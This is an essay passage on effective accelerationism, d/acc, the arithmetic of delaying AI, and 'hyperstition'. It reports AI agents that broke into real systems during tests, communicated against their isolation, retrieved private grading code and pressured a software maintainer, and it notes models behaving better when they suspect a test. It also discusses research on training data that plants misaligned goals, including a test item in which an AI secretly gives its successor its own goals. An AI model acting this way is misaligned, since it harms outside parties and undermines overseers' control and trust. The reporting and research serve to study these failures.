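A defender could say that Verdon is only offering practical advice. Whatever people value, they will keep it longer if they have plenty of energy and can adapt, just as a sailor does better by using the wind. This argument is reasonable, but it is about means. It supports building a civilisation strong enough to protect what people care about, which might include human beings, and it doesn't require the universe to have a will. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen based his case for faster progress entirely on its benefits to people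 in the March 2023 conversation transcribed in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*.

England himself has denied that physics can settle such questions. In Dan Brown's novel *Origin*, a character with England's name and job has a theory that helps a billionaire prove God irrelevant. England responded in a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article, reproduced in the mailing-list thread *Proofs of God?* (2017), that the language of physics "can never address everything that needs to be said about human life". He was disappointed that the character left the theory's implications to clerics and philosophers. Nautilus reports that his later book, *Every Life Is on Fire*, draws on the Hebrew Bible as well as physics because he thinks people need more than science to understand themselves. England wrote the article five years before e/acc existed, but his objection applies to deriving a moral duty from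 his equations.

### Fisher's theorem and the case for variety

The second half of the argument is about how to grow. Verdon and his colleague think that markets with many different competitors will adapt better than any central plan, and they call this a consequence of a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest form, for a population that reproduces in separate generations and passes its fitness on unchanged, it is

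Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

Here w is an individual's fitness (the number of offspring it leaves), w̄ is the average fitness, Var(w) is the variance in fitness, and Δw̄ is the rise in average fitness over one generation.

For example, take two groups of equal size with fitness 1.0 and 1.2. The average is 1.1 and each group is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.1², or 0.01. The average should therefore rise by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. Counting the offspring gives the same answer, because the fitter group grows from 50 per cent of the population to 54.5 per cent, which raises the average to 1.109. With fitness 0.8 and 1.4 instead, the average would still start at 1.1, but the variance would be 0.09 and the rise nine times as large.

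Verdon applied this to politics in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, where he said that going fast requires embracing variance and that control requires suppressing it. He therefore saw slowing AI down and seeking power over it as the same goal.

The theorem shows why variety matters to selection, but selection also uses variety up. In the first example, the fitter group makes up 99 per cent of the population after 25 generations, and the average has almost stopped rising at 1.198. New variety has to come from elsewhere, such as mutation or invention. Fisher also knew that a worsening environment could cancel the gains, and competing companies constantly change their own environment.

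Fitness in the theorem means success at reproducing, so Negarestani's objection to Land, that winning doesn't justify itself, applies here too. A flu virus that spreads faster is fitter, and an app that keeps teenagers awake at night may be fitter than one that lets them sleep. Verdon's fourth step assumes that companies prosper by being useful to civilisation. Many do, but companies can also prosper by polluting a river or deceiving their customers.

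The theorem also leaves out disasters that kill everyone. In evolution, a bad mutation usually harms only the animal that carries it and its descendants, and the others go on reproducing. But suppose that each AI company has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then about 5 per cent with five companies and about 40 per cent with fifty. Each of the fifty would have to be about ten times safer to bring the total risk back down to 5 per cent. Verdon admitted in the same conversation that more variance brings "more potential for downside", but he thought that the greater potential for upside made up for it, which is often true when people can try again after a failure.

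Fisher's theorem doesn't count against regulation. A regulator who could recognise the less fit group in the first example and remove it would raise the average from 1.1 to 1.2 at once, while selection takes more than 25 generations to do nearly as well. The real objection is about knowledge, since regulators can't tell in advance which group is fitter.

### The best case against central control

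The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of that argument in 1945. He argued that prices combine knowledge that no single person has, a view Land shared. A planning office would have to collect that knowledge itself, and much of it would be out of date by the time it arrived.

Verdon and his colleague add that a government that watched everybody would still have to understand what it saw, and people can only follow simple models of a very complicated system. A planner might foresee the first effect of a new rule, and perhaps the second, but not the tenth. The e/acc co-founder known as bayeslord conceded that planning might work for tomorrow or next week, but called it "laughable" over thousands or millions of years.

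They also argue that when central control fails, it fails badly. Information gets distorted on its way up a hierarchy, and everyone below suffers if the person at the top is corrupt or mistaken. When many groups decide for themselves, one can make a mistake while the rest carry on and learn from it. Verdon gave the example of Covid, saying that China made one bet for the whole country while American states tried different policies and could see which worked. Experimenting does have this advantage, but he described the aim as a trade-off between "appeasing worried people" and economic growth, which leaves out the more than one million Americans who died. Infections also crossed state lines, so people in a careful state could suffer from a careless state's experiment.

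The third argument, probably the strongest, is about power. Governments and companies able to stop everyone else from building advanced AI could keep it for themselves. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, bayeslord says that his fears grew after he read Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom suggested that if some future invention made it easy to destroy civilisation, preventing this might take global government and surveillance of nearly everyone. He was describing what safety might require in such a world, though bayeslord took it as a recommendation. It is still reasonable to worry about who would run the surveillance. Andreessen compared the people who would decide on humanity's behalf to Lenin, who was a little-known writer with a complete theory of society until a government found him useful. That warning applies to any grand theory with powerful backers,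 which might include effective accelerationism's own theory about the will of the universe.

These arguments are strong objections to planning a whole economy or giving one organisation permanent control of AI, but weaker objections to particular safety rules. Airlines compete on routes and prices, but their planes must all meet common safety standards, and flying has become extremely safe. An inspector can check a wing for cracks without predicting the economy. Requiring companies to test whether an AI system will attack other computers is more like checking a wing than planning an economy, though the rule works only if the tests can find the problem.

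### Whether competing AIs would be safer

Effective accelerationists also expect competition to make AI itself safer. They argue that the market would align AI in the sense that customers want AI that does what they ask, so companies that sell unreliable systems should lose business. They also argue that no single AI could take over if many people controlled many AIs. Verdon predicted in 2023 that companies would train their own specialised models and that millions of teams experimenting would "always beat out a small group of researchers".

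The third reason, from bayeslord, is defence. If a few organisations keep powerful models to themselves while everyone else's computers stay vulnerable, anyone who steals or copies one will find easy targets. He wants the technology to spread so that everyone's defences improve together, which overlaps with d/acc's emphasis on defence.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reject this "blind faith in markets". They argue that an economy devoted to endless growth would train AI to pursue growth too, possibly at humanity's expense, and that competition rewards speed and profit over safety. They propose treating AI as a commons, favoring tools over independent agents, and designing for "enough" instead of the maximum. The claim about training is too simple, because companies train models to write code or answer questions, not to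 raise GDP. But the point about speed doesn't depend on that claim, since a company that spends an extra six months on safety may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

Events in 2026 gave some evidence about both sides of this dispute. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reported that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers and retrieve private grading code.

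Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

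In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents helped one another instead of keeping one another in check. They all belonged to one company, however, so this isn't a test of what rival companies' AIs would do. It is more awkward for e/acc that four fierce competitors all had the same kind of failure within a few months, probably because they build similar systems and test them in similar ways. Variety protects a population when its members fail differently, so fifty companies that copy one another's methods may offer no more protection than one.

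A company can lose business for harming its own customers, but the market does much less to protect outsiders unless courts or regulators make the company pay. Hugging Face, for example, wasn't buying anything from the agents that attacked it. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate.

Effective accelerationists can fairly reply that central control failed here too, since each company had full authority over its own agents and still couldn't keep them inside the test. A government laboratory with a monopoly might have made the same mistakes and told nobody. The break-ins also support bayeslord's point that ordinary organisations need better defences. Because the break-ins did not cause a catastrophe, the companies had a chance to learn from them.

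There is some sign that they did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had its own incident in July, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because they suspected a test.

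Competition may have encouraged Anthropic to improve its models, since few customers want an AI that breaks into other people's computers. But customers can respond only to failures they hear about, and much of what they know about these failures comes from METR, a non-profit, and from a government institute.

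## The cost of delay and the proposal to speed up only some technologies

Many people with no interest in Land or thermodynamics still think slowing AI down would be a mistake. They expect advanced AI to cure diseases and make people richer, so they conclude that every year of delay means more deaths and less growth. This is the accelerationist argument with the widest appeal, and much of it can be tested with simple arithmetic.

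### The worry about stagnation

The argument grew out of a fear that progress had already slowed. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, has said so since about 2008. Fortune (2014) reported that he thinks impressive computers have masked disappointing progress in energy, transport, medicine and space travel, and that this slowdown explains why American wages have barely grown since 1973. In a 2011 essay that Pollack quoted in *Whither Hence?* (2011), Thiel estimated that the gains from computers and the failures in energy had roughly cancelled each other out. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar case the same year in *The Great Stagnation*. Small differences in growth add up, because an economy growing by 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing by 1 per cent takes 70.

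The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes how Cowen's ideas led to a movement called progress studies, after a 2019 essay he wrote with Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The article treats this movement as separate from the technologists who were reading Land and Yarvin. Thiel has ties to both groups, but his stagnation thesis doesn't need Land's philosophy and fits poorly with it, because Land thought technology was escaping human control, while Thiel thinks most technology has barely advanced.

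American output per hour of work grew by nearly 3 per cent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, and about half as fast over the next two decades. The cause of this slowdown is harder to establish. According to Cannon (2025), in *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*, Thiel blames a growing fear of risk and the regulation that came with it. But productivity growth also slowed in Western Europe and Japan, which had different regulators. People were also complaining about stagnation before the 1970s. *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* quotes the management writer Peter Drucker, who thought in 1967 that economic development had "apparently gone sterile". *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) adds that small improvements can accumulate into something as important as the internet. The Nation (2025) reports that Thiel still expects the stagnation to continue unless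 there is a radical shake-up.

Andreessen (2023) applies this worry to AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He names stagnation and the precautionary principle as enemies. The principle says that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe, and he blames it for the failure to build more nuclear power stations. He thinks AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he calls these deaths "a form of murder".

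Murder normally means killing someone on purpose, and a regulator who delays a drug to check for side effects isn't trying to kill the patients who are waiting. Delay may also save people. In 1960, an American official delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted more evidence, while thousands of babies in other countries where it was sold were born with severe deformities. Andreessen could make the weaker claim that a death from excessive caution matters as much as a death from haste. That seems right, but it also means that he should take deaths from haste as seriously as deaths from caution. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, a critical blog post, notes that he doesn't call deaths caused by too little oversight murder.

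### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73 per cent. If a superintelligence would end death as soon as it arrived, about 60 million people would die because of a year's delay. No assumption about AI's benefits could make the loss among people alive today much larger.

Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average, since 1 per cent of 8.2 billion is 82 million. A year's delay causes at most 60 million deaths, so it saves lives on balance if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. For example, reducing the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent would save more lives than the delay could lose, but reducing it only to 9.5 per cent would save 41 million, and the delay could lose more than that.

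More exactly, let p be the risk of extinction without the delay, p′ the risk after it, and d the share of people who die while waiting and whom a safe AI would have saved. Delay is better when

p − p′ > d(1 − p′)

The factor (1 − p′) is included because waiting leads to deaths that could have been avoided only if the AI would have been safe. When p′ is 9 per cent, the factor lowers the threshold from 0.73 to 0.67 points, a small change that matters far less than other assumptions.

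| Assumption | Present lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 60 million | 0.73 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| Delay makes AI no safer | Up to 60 million | Delay never pays |
| Future people count as much as present ones | Up to 60 million | Close to zero |

New medicines take years to test and distribute, but a year's delay would still push every later cure back by a year. The slow start therefore mostly postpones the deaths caused by the delay rather than reducing their number. The second row of the table applies only if AI could never prevent more than a tenth of deaths.

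The dispute therefore depends on how large the risk is and how much of it a year of delay would remove. AI researchers' median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment, as noted earlier, was 5 or 10 per cent. If the risk of extinction is 5 per cent, a year of delay has to remove about a seventh of it to save as many present lives as it loses. If the risk is half a per cent, a year of delay would lose more present lives than it saved even if it removed all of the risk, unless AI would prevent only some deaths. A delay could also increase the risk, for instance if careful developers stopped and careless ones didn't.

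Longer delays need larger benefits to justify them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, up to 600 million people would die because of the delay, which would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 7 percentage points to make up for those deaths. This would be hard to achieve if the risk is 10 per cent, because the delay would have to remove most of it, but easier if the risk is 50 per cent.

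The same applies to lost growth. If AI would raise incomes by half, a year's delay would cost each person half of their present annual income, while extinction would cost them all of their future income.

### Bostrom's two answers

In his influential paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and estimated that each second of delay in colonising nearby galaxies wastes the chance for more than 100 trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

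Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counted only people who are already alive. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a safe superintelligence could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the risk that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

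(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These limits are compatible with the 0.7 points worked out above because they come from a different comparison. Bostrom's 97 per cent comes from comparing a launch today with never launching. Someone who would accept a 50 per cent risk rather than have no superintelligence should still wait a year if waiting would reduce the risk to 45 per cent.

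The 97 per cent is hard to accept even as an answer to Bostrom's own question. Bostrom writes that the risk can also stand for the share of people who die. One critic therefore imagined a deal that gives 3 per cent of humanity another 1,400 years and kills everybody else today. Most people would be horrified by this deal, yet Bostrom's calculation treats it like a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies. A defender could answer that sharing a risk is fairer than choosing victims, but most of the people sharing this risk would have had no say in taking it.

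Bostrom then asks how long to wait. Nobody needs to wait long if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and waiting achieves little if the research is very slow. The longest waits come in between, and most last less than ten years. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, another year of waiting removes 5 percentage points when the risk is 50 per cent, which is well worth it, but only half a point when the risk is 5 per cent. At today's death rate, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 7 per cent.

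With Bostrom's figures, it stops at roughly 20 per cent. He assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years. But this is more than three times the actual death rate, so it makes short delays look worse than they are. He also includes versions in which people care less about the distant future, or value each extra year of life a little less than the one before. Both usually favour a longer wait.

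In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress and then diminishing returns. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then wait months or a few years before releasing it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, researchers keep testing the system, and the decision to launch depends on the results.

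Andreessen couldn't accept this plan, since the pause at the end is a deceleration. The plan would also be hard to carry out, because companies or governments would have to hold back a system just when it became most valuable, perhaps with rivals only weeks behind. Bostrom acknowledges that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good, and that the best date isn't the same for everyone, because old and sick people lose more by waiting.

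The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who admires some things about Bostrom, counts *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom is more cautious about what he has shown. In the forum version of the paper, he explains that he had planned to cover the risk to humanity's long-term future too but left it out for length, and that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider it. His 2003 argument suggests that including this risk could make a large difference.

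### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology does serious harm, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. Fortune (2023) described his essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. In it, Buterin credits technology with a huge rise in life expectancy over the past century, despite two world wars. He also thinks American regulators are much too slow to approve drugs.

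But Buterin denies that progress automatically repairs the damage it does. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Solar panels became cheap after decades in which worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to fund research. He credits deliberate, coordinated effort rather than an "inexorable 'techno-capital machine'", an idea Andreessen took from Land.

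His alternative, d/acc, starts from the observation that some inventions make attacking easier and others make defending easier. He wants people to speed up the defensive ones, especially those that work without a central authority. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin thinks that freedom lasts longer where defence is easy, and gives Switzerland as an example. Where attacking is easy, people tend to end up under whoever can protect them. He divides defensive technology into four classes:

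| Class | Threats | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defence | War, broken supply chains | Sturdy infrastructure, satellite internet, local production |
| Biological defence | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, quickly made open-source vaccines |
| Cyber defence | Hacking and other attacks where it is clear who the attacker is | Secure operating systems, cryptography |
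| Information defence | Scams, falsehoods and other cases where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Prediction markets, Community Notes on the social network X |

One of his cryptographic examples is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen. Community Notes attaches corrections to posts, and favours notes that people with opposing political views find helpful.

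In *d/acc*, a follow-up to the first essay, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 to show how several modest, imperfect defences could work together. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and cleaner air halves this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of infected people then learn from a cheap test that they are infected and stay at home, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak shrinks without a lockdown.

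Superintelligence is harder to fit into this proposal. Buterin doubts that people could stay in charge of independent machines far cleverer than themselves, and fears that people would end up as pets. He wants developers to build AI tools instead of independent agents, and then to connect people to computers more and more closely, until a superintelligence would be partly human. This would take a long time, and critics asked what he would do if there wasn't enough time.

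### A brake for emergencies

In the 2025 essay, Buterin said the most convincing objection he had heard was that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people have to slow down dangerous technologies as well as speed up good ones. He distrusts most regulations of this kind but agreed to say which he would support in that case. California's proposed AI safety law of 2024, for example, would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a very good one for about $6 million. He also thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from regulation.

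His first proposal is legal liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause. He would start with the users of AI, because they decide what to do with it. He would also extend liability to the companies that build models or offer them as a service, because many users couldn't pay for a disaster. More unusually, he suggests that if an AI hacks into equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm, the equipment's owner should be liable too. This would make some victims of hacking pay for harm done with their equipment, but it would also give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a strong reason to improve their security.

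If liability weren't enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI machines, but not ordinary laptops and phones, would contain a chip that stopped them unless they received three digital signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could secretly keep their own running while switching off everyone else's.

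At most about 1.5 per cent of the people alive today would die because of a two-year pause, so the pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to make up for those deaths. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacency, and if so, a pause would easily reduce the risk by that much. But the design lets each of the three bodies stop most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign. This is odd for a philosophy of decentralisation, and people who share Thiel's fear of totalitarian rule in the name of safety would surely object. Buterin's best defence is that a body that refused to sign couldn't keep AI for itself.

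He regards both proposals as temporary. He expects that what runs only on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years, and that the world would need better defences by then.

### An older idea, and who pays for it

Buterin traces the core of d/acc to differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. Bostrom wanted to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. An example would be funding vaccine research before research that makes viruses more infectious.

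Differential development and d/acc differ on centralized power. A world government that read everyone's messages to catch people making biological weapons might count as a success for differential development, if it worked. Buterin would reject it because he thinks central authorities are often dangerous themselves. He is also more reluctant to slow anything down, partly because he expects whoever cheats to get ahead. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) praised d/acc for not trying to explain everything with a single principle, but thought it left open how markets would have to change.

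That gap matters because many defences are hard to sell. Clean air in a station, for example, protects everyone who passes through, including people who paid nothing for it. Buterin wants to find new ways to fund such public goods. In one of his schemes, deep funding, human jurors answer only narrow questions, such as which of two pieces of software contributed more to a third. Anyone can then enter an AI model that estimates the remaining comparisons, and the combination of models that agrees best with the jurors determines how the money is distributed.

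Some money has already gone to this kind of work. Balvi, which began with an accidental cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, has funded open-source vaccines, cheap tests and early detection of epidemics. It started before d/acc had a name, so its work can't be credited to the idea. After the 2023 essay, the start-up investor Entrepreneur First created a programme called def/acc. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which has roots in effective altruism, advertised the programme alongside a 2024 interview with Buterin. But Buterin admitted in 2025 that private companies with closed designs still led most of the fields he cared about.

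### Objections from both sides

Effective accelerationists accept some safety work. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord calling "reliability engineering" valuable. They disagree with d/acc over whether anyone needs to steer technological development. Verdon and Buterin discussed this in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a 2026 episode of the a16z crypto show. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, summarised Verdon as arguing that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it.

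Buterin's experience with Ethereum counts against this. The network is safer if no single program runs most of it, but more than 70 per cent once depended on one program, Prysm. That share fell below 45 per cent only after community members deliberately switched to alternatives. Markets often produce one dominant supplier, and an AI that could improve itself might pull ahead much faster than Prysm did.

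Safety researchers object that d/acc is too hopeful about defence. Buterin's examples of solved problems, such as smog and ozone depletion, all gave people years to react. London's smog killed thousands of people in 1952, and Britain passed a clean air law four years later, but an extinction would leave nobody to respond. Some critics also doubt that defenders could keep up if AI improved very quickly, because a small lead in intelligence might give an attacker a large advantage. Buterin has replied that strong defences in one area can make up for weak ones in another. This is sometimes true, but secure computers won't stop an engineered biological virus unless its makers have to hack something to produce it.

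The same technology can also serve both defense and attack. Research into how a virus might mutate helps people design vaccines, but it could also help others design weapons. Buterin accepts that some cases are ambiguous but doesn't think this defeats the principle. He is right about many of his examples, such as air filters, which are hard to use as weapons.

AI is a much harder case. A system that finds security flaws helps a company repair its software, but it also helps a criminal break into it. The company has the advantage that one repair can protect every customer, but the criminal needs only one customer who hasn't installed it. Whether such a system favours defence therefore depends less on the system than on how quickly people install repairs. Making owners liable when their equipment is hacked might get them to install repairs sooner, but faster progress in AI would leave them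 less time to do so.

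## Beliefs that make themselves true

Accelerationists and their opponents both make forecasts about AI. The CCRU used the term "hyperstition" for its idea that forecasts can help cause what they describe. People in AI circles have since used the word to promote optimism and to blame those who warn of disaster. Some also use it for the testable claim that AI systems trained on stories about dangerous AI learn to behave like the AI in those stories.

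### From a bank run to a call to the Old Ones

*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) reproduces the four characteristics of hyperstition listed on the CCRU's website. A hyperstition is an "element of effective culture that makes itself real", a fiction that works as a time-travelling device, a "coincidence intensifier", and a "call to the Old Ones", the monsters of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Like Land's "invasion from the future", the time travel can simply mean that people act on what they expect to happen. The Old Ones mostly add atmosphere, though they suit Land's belief that capitalism was summoning something inhuman.

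In 2015, Land defined hyperstition more drily as "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component" and "the experimental (techno)science of self-fulfilling prophecies". He wrote that a hyperstition, unlike a superstition, which is merely false, brings about its own reality by existing as an idea. His example was the economy, where confidence in growth helps to produce it.

The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that comes true because people act on it. In his best-known example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent and all withdraw their money, which makes the bank insolvent.

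Hyperstition extends Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy in two ways. First, an idea can help bring itself about without anyone believing it, so a novel can have the same effect as a rumour. Engineers who built early virtual reality systems borrowed the word "cyberspace" and much of the imagery from William Gibson without mistaking his fiction for fact. Second, people can use hyperstition deliberately, whereas Merton was describing a mistake that good institutions, such as deposit insurance, could prevent. But the concept makes it easy to count only the successes. Science fiction writers predicted flying cars and cities on the Moon for most of the twentieth century, and hardly anybody cites those as hyperstitions.

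A simple equation, which is not the CCRU's, shows when belief matters. Let b be the probability that people give to an event and p the probability it then has:

p = a + s × b

Here a is the probability the event would have if nobody expected it, and s is how much expecting it changes that probability. For an eclipse, s is zero. For a start-up, a might be 0.2, and s might be 0.5 because confident investors give it money. If investors first believe it has an 80 per cent chance of success, its real chance is 60 per cent. If they keep correcting their belief to match the real chance, both settle at 40 per cent, which is double the start-up's chance without any hype and half of what investors first believed.

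A warning that works has a negative s. With a = 0.6 and s = −0.5, the probability settles at 40 per cent, because people who expect trouble prevent some of it. Merton called such cases suicidal prophecies.

### Optimism as a weapon

The founders of e/acc described their movement as a memetic weapon of optimism. A meme is an idea that spreads by imitation. The founders hoped that if enough engineers and investors expected a future of abundance, they would build it. Part of this is plausible. AI companies need enormous sums before they have anything to sell, so investors' confidence affects how quickly AI advances.

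The belief that powerful AI is coming attracts money, which helps make the belief true. But the belief that AI will turn out well could easily make a good outcome less likely, because people who are sure that AI will be safe have less reason to spend money on making it safe.

A strange example of hyperstition in practice began in 2024 with the Infinite Backrooms, a website where pairs of copies of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, talked to each other without a human. The conversations drifted into mysticism, prophecy and obscene jokes, and one of them produced a mock religion based on a pornographic internet image called Goatse. Andy Ayrey, who ran the project, then trained another model, Truth Terminal, on material from these conversations and gave it an account on X. Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer.

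Truth Terminal posted about a coming creature named Goatseus Maximus and wrote, "I'm going to keep writing about it until I manifest it into existence." An anonymous user then created GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke). Truth Terminal endorsed it, and within just over a week the coins were worth over $500 million in total.

Shanahan and Singler call this "a vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition", and it is, but belief can bring about a memecoin more easily than almost anything else. A memecoin has no earnings, so it is worth whatever people expect others to pay for it. In the equation, a is close to zero and s is close to one. When expectations changed, nothing else supported the price, and by the spring of 2025 GOAT had lost most of its value. People also took the decisive steps. Ayrey chose the training material, a stranger made the coin and traders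 bought it.

### Whether the doomers are to blame

In 2026, Verdon used the idea against his opponents, saying that doomers "hyperstition their own nightmares". Warnings could cause the danger they describe by changing how people or AI systems behave.

There is decent evidence that warnings have changed what people do. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a forum discussion, links to a 2023 post in which Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone to speed up human-level AI, because he had got many founders interested in the subject and helped DeepMind find funding. The discussion also lists *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that urged America to stay ahead of China in AI, as something that may have encouraged a race. Musk's account of why he co-founded OpenAI after his quarrel with Page is another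 example.

This is an odd complaint for an accelerationist to make, because the warnings seem to have caused acceleration. The complaint also doesn't show that the warnings were wrong, because a race towards superintelligence is a nightmare only if superintelligence is dangerous for some reason other than the race.

The claim about AI systems is newer and easier to test. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant, for example by showing it good answers and rewarding it for giving similar ones. A pretrained model given a scene that opens with "You are an AI" continues it in the way its training text makes likely, and that text includes a lot of writing about AIs that turn on people.

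In 2024, Shanahan and Singler described the hopeful version of this as "alignment through hyperstition", the idea that if people publish stories about benevolent AI, later models will train on them and become more benevolent. They noticed that some people who coaxed strange conversations out of Claude did so partly to influence future training data.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, turned the pessimistic version into a research question in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He argued that training a model to predict a blog post about powerful AIs having bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies in small models, and then have a large laboratory try the best ones.

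Readers raised good objections. Turner had cited a finding that a passage about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, strongly influenced a model's answer about being shut down. One reader pointed out that he had left out the next most influential passage, which the reader took as a sign that the model would have understood self-preservation without the fiction. Another expected a much more capable AI to rediscover deception on its own. Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals supports this, because it doesn't depend on an AI having read any stories. Turner himself called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

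### Training models on good and bad examples

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version saw ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of banned terms to remove most discussion of AI, which affected about 9 per cent of documents. Other versions saw ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly.

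They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option on the 2,671 questions that had matching synthetic documents. The last column gives the result after post-training, when the researchers told the models they were AI assistants.

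| Change to the training text | Bad choices after pretraining | Bad choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad AIs added in the last tenth | 67% | 47% |
| Bad AIs added at the very end | 74% | 48% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good AIs added in the last tenth | 6% | 20% |
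| Good AIs added at the very end | 1% | 14% |

The effect of the good examples went beyond memorised answers. On 1,503 further questions for which nobody had written documents, the examples cut bad choices after pretraining from 40 to 6 per cent.

The evidence about bad examples is much less clear. When the researchers added them throughout pretraining, the model did slightly worse at first and no worse on the further questions. After post-training, it made bad choices 27 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for the model pretrained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise bad behaviour early may make a model easier to train out of it. Bad examples did lasting harm only when they were added late. Real warnings about AI are scattered across the internet, so adding examples throughout pretraining is the more natural comparison, although removing this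 text did help.

The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that chose at random, or always picked the first option, would score 50 per cent. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one answer position, so its 45 per cent may partly reflect confusion rather than a habit learned from *The Terminator*.

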